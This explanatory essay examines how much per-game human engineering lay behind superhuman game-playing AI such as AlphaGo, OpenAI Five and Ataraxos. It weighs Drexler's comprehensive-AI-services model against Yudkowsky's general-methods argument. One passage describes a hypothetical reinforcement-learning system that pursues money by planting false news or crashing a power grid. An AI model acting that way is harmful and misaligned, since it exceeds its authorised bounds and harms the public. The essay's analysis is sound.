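# What the engineering behind superhuman game-playing AI says about AI built as services

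## The game-playing systems and the human work behind them

Games have served as test problems for artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the basic design of a chess program to a 1952 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, and IBM's Deep Blue still used that design when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Since 2016, newer systems that learn largely by playing have surpassed the best humans at Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess), Stratego and a restricted form of the video game Dota 2. The first of these, AlphaGo, could play only Go. For each system, people chose the learning method, wrote the code that connects the program to the game, ran the computers and often supplied their own knowledge of good play.

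Observers draw different lessons from superhuman game-playing systems about how advanced AI gets made. Some take the record as support for comprehensive AI services (CAIS), the researcher Eric Drexler's model in which general AI capability comes from many task-focused systems and from the development processes that produce them. On this "service reading", people direct development and each product is narrow, as when a team builds a player for a single game. Others look at AlphaGo's successors and conclude that simple, general learning algorithms replace game-specific human work, which is the "general-methods reading". An anniversary essay by a co-founder of Google DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, contains parts of both readings. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls the company's scientific models highly specialized and argues that fundamental breakthroughs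 need general systems. He expects those general systems to call on specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### How a system chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to reduce the search, and AlphaGo learned to use both. A program can stop partway along a line of play and estimate who is winning, and it can consider only moves that seem plausible.

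AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016. Professional commentators at first thought its Move 37 in the second game was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. According to Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo*, the chance of anyone using the move was 1 in 10,000.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is the probability that AlphaGo's policy network gave to Move 37. The policy network is a neural network, a mathematical function with many numbers that are adjusted during training. It takes in the board position and gives a probability for each legal move. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet server, so its output is in effect a guess about what a good human would play. On positions it hadn't seen before, it predicted the human's move correctly 57% of the time.

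The next stage was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions. AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward during the game. In self-play, a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training program made the winner's moves a little more probable and the loser's a little less. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated humans. DeepMind then had the improved copy play itself millions of times and used the results to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Each of the 30 million training positions came from a different game, because a network trained on whole games had memorized the results. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result.

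Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) puts these parts together. It is a form of look-ahead that samples lines of play and spends more effort on the promising ones. AlphaGo ran many thousands of simulated lines from the current position, and at each step of a line it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(N_total) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result so far of lines through that move, on a scale from −1 to +1. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N counts the visits to the move, N_total counts the visits to all the moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. At the end of each line, the program scored the position reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of quickly playing out the game. It then added that score to the average of every move in the line. When time ran out, it played the move with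 the most visits.

An example with invented visit counts shows how the search can still end up choosing a move that humans almost never play. Suppose c is 5, the value DeepMind used in an earlier match, and every Q is zero. A natural-looking move has P = 0.3 and an odd one has P = 0.0001. After 100 simulations, 60 of them through the natural move, the second term of the formula is about 0.25 for the natural move and 0.005 for the odd one, so the search does not try the odd move. After 100,000 simulations, 50,000 of them through the natural move, the figures are about 0.009 and 0.16, so the search now tries the odd move. If the evaluations of lines through it stay high, its Q rises and the search visits it more often.

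All of this needs a simulator, software that runs the game so a system can play it many times in training. AlphaGo's search also needed the rules to compute the position after each move. A Go simulator is a small program, but Dota 2 runs on hundreds of thousands of lines of code that the game's developer wrote and keeps changing.

### Which systems were superhuman

"Superhuman" here means stronger than the strongest human players, and a high ranking does not establish that. DeepNash, DeepMind's system for the hidden-piece board game Stratego, has only a high ranking. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts it at human-expert level, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its rank on the Gravon games site as third. Ataraxos, a later Stratego system from four American universities, is superhuman by this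 definition. It beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to one with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Cicero, Meta's system for Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate alliances in conversation, likewise has only a high ranking. It finished in the top tenth of the regular players in an online league, but nobody has shown that it can beat the best.

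A superhuman system can still lose, and its makers may have simplified the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Twenty-nine teams still beat it, and it could play with or against only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. In Go, programs are now far enough ahead of human players for handicap matches. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, beat the open-source program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start in each game. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the opening of the deciding game, though few in the Go world had expected a human to win the match.

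The newest entry in the table is an agent trained by a small academic group and described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026). Generals.io is a browser game in which armies spread across a grid and each player sees only the cells near their own.

| Year | System | Game | Developer | Result | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
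| 2016 | AlphaGo | Go | DeepMind | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Yes |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Go | DeepMind | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 | Yes |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | DeepMind | Beat a leading program in each game | Yes |
| 2019 | MuZero | Chess, shogi, Go, Atari games | DeepMind | Matched AlphaZero at the board games without a rulebook to search with | Yes, at the board games |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | OpenAI | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Yes, with 17 of 117 heroes |
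| 2019 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | DeepMind | Ranked above 99.8% of active players | Not shown |
| 2022 | DeepNash | Stratego | DeepMind | Ranked third on the Gravon site | No |
| 2022 | Cicero | Diplomacy | Meta | Top 10% in an online league | Not shown |
| 2025–26 | Ataraxos | Stratego | Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU, Stanford | Beat a four-time world champion 15–1, with four draws | Yes |
| 2026 | Generals.io agent | Generals.io | Charles University and partners | Beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18 | Yes |

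### Five kinds of human work

Per-game engineering is the human work of making an AI system play one particular game, excluding work that carries over to other games. The human work behind a game-playing system, whether or not it carries over, falls into five categories: the team, the architecture and algorithm, the interface, the training infrastructure and the supplied game knowledge.

The team covers the people and their judgement about what to try, what to drop and when the system is good enough to face a champion. The AlphaGo paper lists 20 authors and what each of them did. Eight worked on the search, twelve on the neural networks, four on the framework for testing the program and six on management and advice. The numbers add up to more than 20 because many people did several jobs.

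The architecture is the shape of the neural network, and the algorithm is the rule by which it learns. OpenAI Five used a network of about 159 million adjustable numbers with a built-in memory, and a standard learning rule called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The team considered several alternatives but kept PPO because it was the first to make any progress. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details, even some large ones, for historical reasons or on the basis of early trials, because each full experiment cost so much.

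A game-playing system's interface encodes the information it receives about the game and the actions it can take. AlphaZero's designers had to write a separate interface for each board game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network's input as a stack of grids, 17 for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi, which record the positions of the pieces and details such as castling rights. The network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves in chess and 11,259 in shogi. OpenAI Five reads some 16,000 numbers from the game at each step instead of looking at a screen. These numbers cover nearly everything a human player could find out by clicking around, and the system receives them all at once.

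Training infrastructure is the hardware and software used to run training, including the simulator. OpenAI ran Dota 2 on one set of machines, chose moves on another and updated the network on a third, which had up to 1,536 graphics processors (GPUs). For Generals.io, Straka and colleagues rewrote the game to run on a GPU. The old simulator ran about 8,800 turns a second on a 64-thread processor, and the new one ran 42.8 million on a single GPU. They then had to show that the new version matched the original, so they ran 145 automated tests and replayed 10,000 real games, checking them cell by cell.

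Supplied game knowledge is anything the builders give a system about playing well, or arrange so that the system doesn't have to learn it. AlphaGo had human games to imitate and hand-made input features, such as one marking the points where a "ladder", a well-known chasing sequence, would capture stones. OpenAI Five had shaped rewards, which were extra points for events such as collecting resources, and the team chose them using its own familiarity with Dota 2. Some of its behaviour was scripted, with hand-written rules rather than the network deciding the order in which heroes bought items. It also played under rule restrictions, such as the limit of 17 heroes.

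The line between interface and knowledge is not sharp. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues list the board-shaped encoding as domain knowledge, along with the rules and the typical number of legal moves. A workable test is whether the item could come straight from the rulebook. Castling rights could, so they belong to the interface, but the ladder feature counts as knowledge because it describes tactics. Developers can also build knowledge into the training setup. The Generals.io agent learned from wins and losses alone, with no human games and no shaped rewards, but its developers began training with the two bases 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the gap in stages. At the normal distance, a beginner moving at random would hardly ever find the enemy base, so it would have nothing to learn from.

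### Shared and marginal effort

Some of this work is done once and serves many games. The rest comes round again with each new game. If F stands for the shared effort and m1, m2 and so on for the extra, or marginal, effort that each further game needs, the total effort for n games is

E(n) = F + m1 + m2 + ... + mn

The m terms represent the engineering done for each game. The two readings differ on how large those terms are and whether they shrink. The effort behind a single system can't show which reading is right, because it gives only the sum F + m1.

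Suppose one research group needs 60 person-months to develop a general method and then 2 for each game. Another needs 10 person-months to build shared tools and then 20 for each game.

| Games built | F = 60, m = 2 | F = 10, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 30 |
| 2 | 64 | 50 |
| 3 | 66 | 70 |
| 10 | 80 | 210 |

The first group puts twice as much effort into its first game as the second group does, so anyone who saw only that game would conclude that the first group had the laborious, hand-built system. By the third game the second group has spent more effort in total, and by the tenth it has averaged 21 person-months a game against the first group's 8. The effort behind a first system can therefore mislead in either direction. A huge project may produce a method that makes the next ten games take almost no work, while a small project may produce nothing reusable.

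Real projects do not record F and m separately, and work can move from one to the other later. In 2015 nearly all of the DeepMind team's work on AlphaGo was work on Go, but two years later AlphaZero built on much of it to play chess, which made it shared effort. F also has no clear starting date. Plaat calls AlphaGo's techniques the culmination of decades of research by many people, and MCTS dates from 2006. The size of m depends on how much the next game differs from the last. Chess, like Go, is a board game in which both players see everything, while Dota 2 involves hidden information, a team of five and some 20,000 decisions in a game.

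A low m can indicate either a general component, which people can use to build systems for many tasks, or a task-general system, a single trained system that performs many tasks itself. AlphaZero is a general component. One algorithm, with nearly the same settings, handled three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so the table's three-game entry does not describe a task-general system.

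### Why author lists and computing bills mislead

Nobody publishes person-months, and author counts are a poor substitute. The AlphaGo paper has 20 authors for one game and the AlphaZero paper has 13 for three, but this comparison overstates the fall in work per game, because nine of the 13 were also listed on the AlphaGo paper and brought what they had built there. Author counts also leave out hours. OpenAI's paper lists its 25 authors alphabetically, with no distinction between a person who spent ten months on the project and one who spent three weeks.

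Small teams, by contrast, make the work behind a system look smaller than it was. Three people made the Generals.io agent, and David Wu developed KataGo, at first with computing power from his employer, a trading firm. Wu could start from methods that DeepMind had published. The Generals.io group could start from PPO, and two of its members had built an earlier simulator and agent for the same game. Despite its short author list, the Generals.io agent took a good deal of game-specific engineering, because a fast simulator of Generals.io is of no use for any other game.

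The amount of computing used to train a system is also a poor measure of the human work behind it. AlphaZero ran the same algorithm on all three of its board games, but training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, largely because of board size and game length. DeepMind had trained the strongest earlier Go versions for about 100 times as long as AlphaZero, but that doesn't show that they took 100 times as much human work.

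Engineering can substitute for some computing. Ataraxos learned Stratego in a week on 16 GPUs, plus four days on four more GPUs to train a network that guesses the hidden pieces. Its makers estimate that it played about a thirty-fourth as many training games as DeepNash and became stronger, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). Some of that saving came from human work on a purpose-built simulator and a better training schedule. Low computing use may mean that a method was general and easy to apply, or that clever people spent months reducing the computing it needed.

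Better evidence comes from what the builders had to redo when they applied a method to a second game. The AlphaZero paper lists this work, and the team behind Ataraxos later worked on other games, including the cooperative card game Hanabi. The comparison is harder for OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Cicero because their developers published each system for only one game.

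## The case that these systems were built as services

Building a system for one game and stopping there is roughly what Eric Drexler's model predicts. He set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler started from the observations that AI systems come out of research and development and that they perform tasks for somebody. Many people who thought about advanced AI at the time instead pictured a single agent that would act in the world, improve itself and end up better than humans at everything. He thought this picture was based too closely on the human mind.

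Drexler defines a "service" as a task performed for a client, who may be a person or another program. In a talk with the same title, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), he added that a service takes bounded time and resources. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to keep producing new services. When someone wants a task done that no existing system can do, a development process builds a system for it. Neither the older systems nor the process has to become an all-purpose agent.

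Drexler lists beating Go masters among the services of his day, next to translating languages, steering cars and recognising faces. He says little else about games. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar got their best-known results after he finished writing, and DeepNash, Cicero and Ataraxos came years later. Describing all these systems as services therefore partly means applying his general argument to systems he didn't discuss.

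### Learning ability and competence

People call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because the expert solves hard problems. Drexler argues that discussions of superintelligence confuse these two abilities. They usually occur together in humans, but a person can have one without the other. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, we would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance. They train a system, freeze it and release it as fixed software, which can then perform without learning further. The rewards that shaped a game-playing system during training play no part in its later games.

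In his talk, Drexler called AlphaZero "superintelligent in the narrow domain of Go". AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi, but it has a separate trained network for each game, so the description fits its Go network.

Drexler considers this the normal case. In his view, a perfectly general learning algorithm would make it possible to learn any particular task, but someone would still have to provide the time, data and computing for that task. AlphaZero is good evidence that a general learning algorithm need not produce a generally competent system. It is much weaker evidence that developers will keep separating general learning from general competence, since DeepMind could have had many reasons for training three networks, including convenience.

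### The development pipeline in a game project

Drexler describes AI development as close to ordinary engineering. Research produces general components and training methods. Developers with a particular application in mind choose among these, combine them with existing resources, and train the system on data and performance measures specific to the task. They then revise it based on the results. Testing, release and upgrades follow, as with any other software.

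| Step in the pipeline | What it means for a game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | Invent learning rules, types of network and search methods | MCTS dates from 2006, ten years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |
| Task definition | Choose the game and the version of it | OpenAI limited Dota 2 to 17 heroes |
| Choice of components | Pick a network and a learning rule | OpenAI kept PPO because it was the first to make any progress |
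| Existing resources | Collect human games, a simulator and earlier code | DeepMind had about 30 million positions from an internet Go server |
| Performance measure | Decide what earns reward | AlphaGo received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss |
| Training and revision | Run the training, study the results, change the set-up | The Generals.io team widened the gap between the bases in stages |
| Testing and release | Play strong opponents | OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against the public |

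People made the decisions in every row, so these systems closely fit the description of AI built as services. But we can learn little about the nature of intelligence from this, because a team writing a tax program also chooses a task, picks components and tests the product.

Drexler's more distinctive prediction is that the steps of the pipeline will remain as machines take over parts of it. Human developers could stay involved in any step, but he expects their work to shift over time from technical implementation to describing the task and judging the performance. In a game project, software would choose the components and do much of the revision, while people would still say which game they wanted and what counted as playing it well.

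Drexler therefore expects the need for heavy engineering to shrink. In the talk, he recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training begins, would always need human judgement. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?", and a DeepMind paper then showed software choosing them better than people. He was more cautious about the deeper parts of research, and in the report he expected fundamental innovations and the framing of new problems for automated search to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

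### Reinforcement learning as a way of making products

Drexler regards reinforcement learning as a technique for developing systems, even though learning by playing for reward, as AlphaGo's successors did, can look unlike engineering a product. He therefore said yes when a questioner at the 2018 talk asked whether his model was compatible with end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which a single network learns the whole path from input to action without separately designed stages.

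Drexler's 2019 report separates three levels that the phrase "reinforcement learning agent" tends to merge: the developers, the training system and the trained player. AlphaGo's training system ran games, recorded the results and adjusted the networks, but received no reward of its own. The player chose moves, and DeepMind's staff decided which training algorithms to keep, change or drop. Drexler describes the algorithms as competing for the developers' approval, which is a fair account of how OpenAI came to train OpenAI Five with PPO.

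On this account, rewards are signals that developers adjust to get the behaviour they want. One of Drexler's examples is DeepMind's work on training a single agent to play several Atari games. The games keep score on different scales. If one awards thousands of points at a time and another awards single points, a network that learns from the total will learn almost entirely from the first. The researchers therefore had to rescale the rewards for each game and each stage of training. Similarly, the OpenAI Five team gave bonus points for collecting resources to steer the learning towards wins.

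Drexler concedes that end-to-end training produces black boxes whose parts don't correspond to recognisable subtasks, but he argues that these boxes will stay limited in scope. In 2017 researchers were still struggling to transfer learning between similar games, so he saw no reason to expect that one undifferentiated system would be the best way to learn conversation, driving and AI research at once. In the talk he asked what the reward would be for a system meant to learn organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control tennis-playing robots. He thought it made more sense to call these several tasks than one.

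This argument is strong for games and less certain elsewhere. A game's rulebook lists the legal moves and defines winning, so training on that reward naturally produces a narrow player. Most work that people would like AI to do has no rulebook, so even many narrow game players are weak evidence about whether, say, an AI research assistant will also be narrow. The point about transfer is also weak because it rests on a technical difficulty from 2017 that later research might remove.

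Drexler acknowledges that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a bounded product either. He imagines a system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might profit from betting against a company's shares and then planting false news or crashing a power grid. AlphaGo had no such opportunity, because nothing outside the board affected the result of a game. The blogger Scott Alexander raises a related doubt in his review of the report, *Book Review* (Alexander, 2019). If developers wanted an all-round reasoner and trained it in simulations of the world, much as AlphaGo trained in games against itself, he thinks the process might resemble human evolution closely enough to produce agent-like drives, even if the developers didn't want an agent.

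### Why Drexler expects specialisation

Drexler's case for narrow products begins with human organisations. A chemical company employs organic chemists, mechanical engineers, accountants and people who deal with customers. Their subjects depend little on one another, which is why they can train at the same time and largely why they work separately. Drexler sees little to gain from merging their daily work in one mind or one machine. A black box that did all four jobs would have to reproduce the same divisions inside itself, where nobody could inspect them.

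Alexander makes the same point by comparing the human body with machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, whereas engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun. He adds that Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate AIs in 2019, and that nobody had a reason to write one program that did both jobs.

Games seem to suit this argument. Ladders matter in Go but don't exist in Stratego, and bluffing about hidden pieces is useless in Go because both players see everything. A system that played both games would have to learn two largely separate bodies of knowledge. But the argument depends on the tasks having little in common. If there is a general skill of planning or of modelling an opponent, a system trained on many games might learn each new one faster than a specialist starting from nothing. Alexander raises a similar worry about rare and unfamiliar problems,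 such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. There are few past cases to train on, so people rely on common sense, which they seem to get from knowing something about thousands of subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler accepts that some services will need such broad knowledge, but doesn't think those services need to be agents.

Drexler also cites a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small networks called experts. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, which let the designers increase the model's capacity about a thousandfold. During training, the experts came to specialise in particular features of grammar and meaning without being assigned them. Drexler takes this to suggest that dividing labour helps even within what looks like a single task. The example supports the idea that competent systems contain specialists, but because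 these specialists emerged inside one system trained as a whole, it gives little support to the idea that people must build and train them separately.

### The learning kernel and general components

Drexler does not predict that AI methods will be as narrow as AI products. His idea of a "learning kernel", a compact system that can produce many other systems, shows this most clearly. Developers give the kernel computing power, some auxiliary components and a set of test tasks, and it generates systems that perform those tasks to a required standard. The kernel counts as general if the tasks are varied and difficult enough. Drexler's suggested tasks include translation, robot control, theorem proving and spacecraft design.

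Kernels compete to be compact. Drexler describes the quantity to minimise in words, and in symbols it comes to

cost(K) = a × L(K) + b × R(K)

where L(K) is the length of the shortest code from which one can build kernel K, R(K) is the computing and other resources that K uses up in producing its systems, and a and b are weights. Drexler puts most of the weight on length. Any kernel whose products fail the test tasks is out of the running.

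An example with invented numbers shows why this competition favors leaving out game knowledge. Measure L in megabytes and R in GPU-days, and let a = 1 and b = 0.1. One kernel consists of 1 megabyte of learning code and 1,000 megabytes of human Go games, and needs 500 GPU-days, so its aL + bR is 1,001 + 50 = 1,051. Another has only the learning code and needs 2,000 GPU-days to make up for the missing games, so its total is 1 + 200 = 201. The second kernel has the lower total and wins, although it uses four times the computing. Anyone who wanted a general kernel would therefore leave out the human games, and DeepMind also moved in that direction after AlphaGo.

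Drexler, however, was considering developers who have a powerful self-improving system they can't trust, and who want to use its skill at building AI without the rest of what it has learned. Selecting for compactness would remove geography, history and any other knowledge that could contribute to a dangerous plan. He remarks that a world-beating Go system doesn't need to "know" that it is playing a game, and that a kernel able to generate systems that learn Go, language and vision could know even less. He offers the scheme as an example of what developers could do, but adds that AI researchers already work on fairly compact kernels, namely architectures and algorithms that take in information through training.

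AlphaZero's algorithm is a modest learning kernel in this sense, with Go, chess and shogi as its test tasks. Drexler's definition lets a kernel draw on auxiliary components, and for AlphaZero these include the rules of each game and the encoding of its board and moves, all of which people wrote. The cost formula counts bits and computing but not human hours. A kernel could be tiny and fully general while each new game still took months of work on its simulator and interface, so a short algorithm doesn't by itself show that adding a game takes little effort.

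Readers who discussed the report's predictions online soon after it appeared raised this question of generality. One predicted that where a breakthrough relied on tricks specific to one domain, more general designs would replace it fairly quickly if major laboratories kept working on the problem. This reader saw the prediction as inspired by CAIS. Another found that confusing, having understood Drexler to predict poor returns on building general services. The first reader replied that the poor returns apply to task-general systems, not to general components. In one example, a system with a broad understanding of the world that was used only for surgery would probably do worse than one specialised in surgery. In the other, Google Translate's engineers did better with general neural networks trained end to end than with older programs that worked out each sentence's grammar by hand-written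 steps, so the components became more general even though the service still only translated.

The same reader granted that Drexler probably disagreed about how important generality is. But Drexler's wider argument gives some reason to expect more general designs to win out. If AI research keeps improving the shared components, every service built from them also improves, so good general components are very valuable.

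Drexler's distinction between research and engineering also supports the service reading. He writes that good basic research looks for new and preferably simple systems, while good engineering combines reliable parts in whatever complicated arrangement the job requires. He thought training neural networks from a blank slate was probably the best way to find out what they could do, even for someone who expected mixed systems to dominate in practical use. AlphaZero fits his description of research, so someone who holds the service reading can accept it as a fine experiment and still expect working products to contain many specialized parts.

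### What the service reading commits its holders to

If general algorithms and hand-built systems both fit CAIS, its claims must be about something other than the amount of engineering. Four of Drexler's claims apply to games. The last column lists findings that would count against each claim, though Drexler did not propose these tests himself.

| Claim | What it means for games | What would count against it |
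|---|---|---|
| Products are narrow | Each trained system plays one game, or a few similar ones | One trained system plays many different games as well as the specialists do, at similar cost |
| People choose the task | Developers decide which game to play and what counts as success | Systems choose their own tasks, and developers find this more useful |
| Human roles shift | Work moves from writing code to describing the game and judging play | Each new game takes as much hand-written code as the last, even as tools improve |
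| No single architecture is best for everything | The best network for Go differs from the best for faces or for translation | One architecture does best at all three |

Drexler states the last claim cautiously, saying it "would be surprising" if a single network architecture turned out to be the best for proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. An architecture that did all three well wouldn't refute him, since his claim is about what is best.

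The claims are also fairly independent. A laboratory could build one system that played fifty games while its staff still chose all fifty. That would count against the first claim but not the second. Per-game engineering bears most directly on the third claim. Because that claim is about a trend, a lot of hand-written code behind a single system doesn't contradict it. Testing it requires comparing projects over time, preferably on games of similar difficulty.

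### Does CAIS predict too little?

A critic can reply that these results give the service reading little support, because its proponents count opposite results in its favor. They cite the months OpenAI spent fitting a system to Dota 2 as an example of human-directed development, and DeepMind's removal of human knowledge from AlphaGo as an example of better general components.

The complaint is right about the amount of engineering, and simple probabilities show how far it goes. Suppose, using invented figures, that before looking at a new system, someone who holds the service reading gives even odds to heavy and light per-game engineering, while someone who holds the general-methods reading gives light engineering 80%. If the work turns out to be light, that was more likely on the general-methods reading, by 0.8 to 0.5, and an open-minded observer should shift their odds towards that reading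 by a factor of 1.6. If the work turns out to be heavy, the odds should shift towards the service reading by 0.5 to 0.2, a factor of 2.5. So the record can move opinion, but a light project always counts somewhat against the service reading, even if its holders can accommodate it. The reader who separated components from systems conceded that CAIS, while not ruling out AlphaGo Zero, plausibly predicted it less strongly than did the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects general algorithms to take AI a long way quickly.

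The best defence is that CAIS has always been mainly a theory of how the work on a system is organised, rather than how much work the system takes. It concerns whether the general ability sits in the development process or in the product, and who decides what the product is for. Evidence could show the view to be wrong on those questions. For example, Drexler's argument from specialisation would be seriously weakened if the strongest Go player in the world were also the strongest translator, and its owners had found no advantage in building two systems.

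That defence works only if the word "service" has limits, and Drexler defines it very broadly. He counts agents as services when their tasks are bounded. He pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with broader services as bigger tiles, and gives no size at which a tile stops being narrow. A system that played every board game ever published could count as one large tile. He also treats the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) as equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence, so CAIS already includes anything useful a general agent could do. This is consistent, but it means that only the way abilities are packaged, and not the abilities themselves, could count as evidence against the model.

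A further difficulty is that Drexler offers the model both as a description of AI development and as advice. He thinks that building bounded services is safer and that developers are largely doing so already. If they stopped, the description would be wrong, but the advice might still be good. Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after several months of conversations with Drexler. He thought the ideas important but remained sceptical of many of the conclusions. For game-playing systems only the description matters, and the fairest way to test it is against the four claims in the table, ignoring the wider definitions.

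### What changed after language models

Large language models soon challenged the claim about narrow products more than any game had. They learn to predict text, and by 2023 a single one, OpenAI's GPT-4, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler, who had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, reviewed his report that year. He judged that its abstract model still fitted events well, though the technology had gone far from anything he had anticipated.

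Drexler's revised view is that general systems make specialisation easier. Developers adapt a broad model to a job with extra training, reinforcement learning or written instructions, and the adapted version tends to be cheaper, better and more reliable at that job. He notes that reinforcement learning systems have also gained from broad earlier training while remaining specialised in practical use. His report had argued that combining broad abilities in a single agent would add complexity for no benefit. He now accepts that language models weaken this argument significantly, though not decisively. He also thinks that general agents might be easier to reach than he had supposed, and that somebody will probably build them even though services make them less valuable.

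Others disagreed about how much of Drexler's model still held. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay, excuses Drexler for missing foundation models, the broad models that developers adapt to many uses, because the idea was so new when he wrote. It concludes that the core of CAIS may be sound but needs an update. In the discussion of the essay, one participant argued that Drexler had described separate services that people would combine like tools, whereas the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models. The participant also said that every copy of GPT-4 had the same memories and much the same values. The other side agreed that GPT-4's generality and lack of separate modules counted against Drexler, but said it was still a bounded service because it answered requests and did not coordinate with its copies in pursuit of long-term goals. They added that human assistants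 are general too, yet human work is divided into specialised jobs.

Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different rows of the table. The critics are right that a model that translates and writes code is not a narrow product in the 2019 sense. But people still chose the tasks, at least for GPT-4 as OpenAI sold it in 2023. Defenders of the service reading now have to locate the narrowness in how people adapt and use a system, since it may no longer lie in what the system can do. This revised claim is weaker, and the game-playing record can't do much to test it because each of those systems was trained from scratch for one game.

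Drexler still argues from specialisation in his later essays. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an admirer's guide to them, lists among their themes the prospect that small models working together will outcompete large ones on narrow tasks. Games offer a direct test. If Drexler is right, purpose-built players like Ataraxos should keep their lead over general models with far more computing power behind them.

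## The case that general methods replace per-game engineering

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go from self-play without any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented it as progress on AI research's old ambition of creating algorithms that become superhuman in the hardest domains "with no human input". Many successful systems of the time were specialized and relied on enormous amounts of human expertise and data. Silver and Hassabis wrote that for some problems such knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

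A company that doesn't need task-specific expertise has less reason to build a separate product by hand for each task. On the general-methods view, AlphaGo Zero was an early sign that this would happen well beyond Go.

### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) used the program as evidence in an argument with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008. They disagreed about "foom", a rapid rise in one AI system's ability that leaves the rest of the world far behind. Hanson thought AI would improve much as economies do, through knowledge and parts that many firms build up and exchange. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into architecture would matter much more. Both used "architecture" broadly, for the basic design of a mind or program rather than its knowledge, so here it includes the learning algorithm as well as the shape of the network.

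Yudkowsky was writing about the speed of progress, more than a year before Drexler's report came out, but most of his premises concern how much specialised work an AI system needs. He begins with the knowledge Go players had built up over centuries, including tactics and *joseki*, the standard sequences of moves in the corners, which experts taught to children. DeepMind discarded all of it and the program got stronger. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be arguing that accumulated knowledge of this kind would stop AI from improving quickly in many fields at once.

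He adds that the architecture became simpler. AlphaGo Zero used one network instead of AlphaGo's two, and no hand-made input features. If progress came from adding specialised parts, one would expect the stronger program to have more of them.

Hanson expected that adapting AI to any particular domain would take many components, which different companies would develop and sell to one another, so no single laboratory could get far ahead. DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero without needing such a market. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who couldn't copy AlphaGo Zero lacked either Google's specialised chips or DeepMind's skill at using ideas that were already public.

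Finally, Yudkowsky points to how fast Go programs improved. Within about two years, they went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman after three days of self-play. No program redesigned itself along the way. Yudkowsky concedes that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI, but argues that if even a fully general AI would have to improve slowly, one domain at a time, with help from a large market, then a far less general system should not have done so well without any of that.

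AlphaGo Zero learned Go in days because its computers played very fast, but it needed far more practice than a human professional. It played about 5 million games. One reader of the post guessed that a serious player gets through 44,000 in a lifetime, and by that estimate AlphaGo Zero played more than a hundred times as many games as any one human does. The reader also guessed that 120 million people have played seriously, which makes about 5 trillion games in total, and so called AlphaGo Zero a million times more efficient than human civilisation. Others objected that people learn Go largely by solving set problems and discussing positions.

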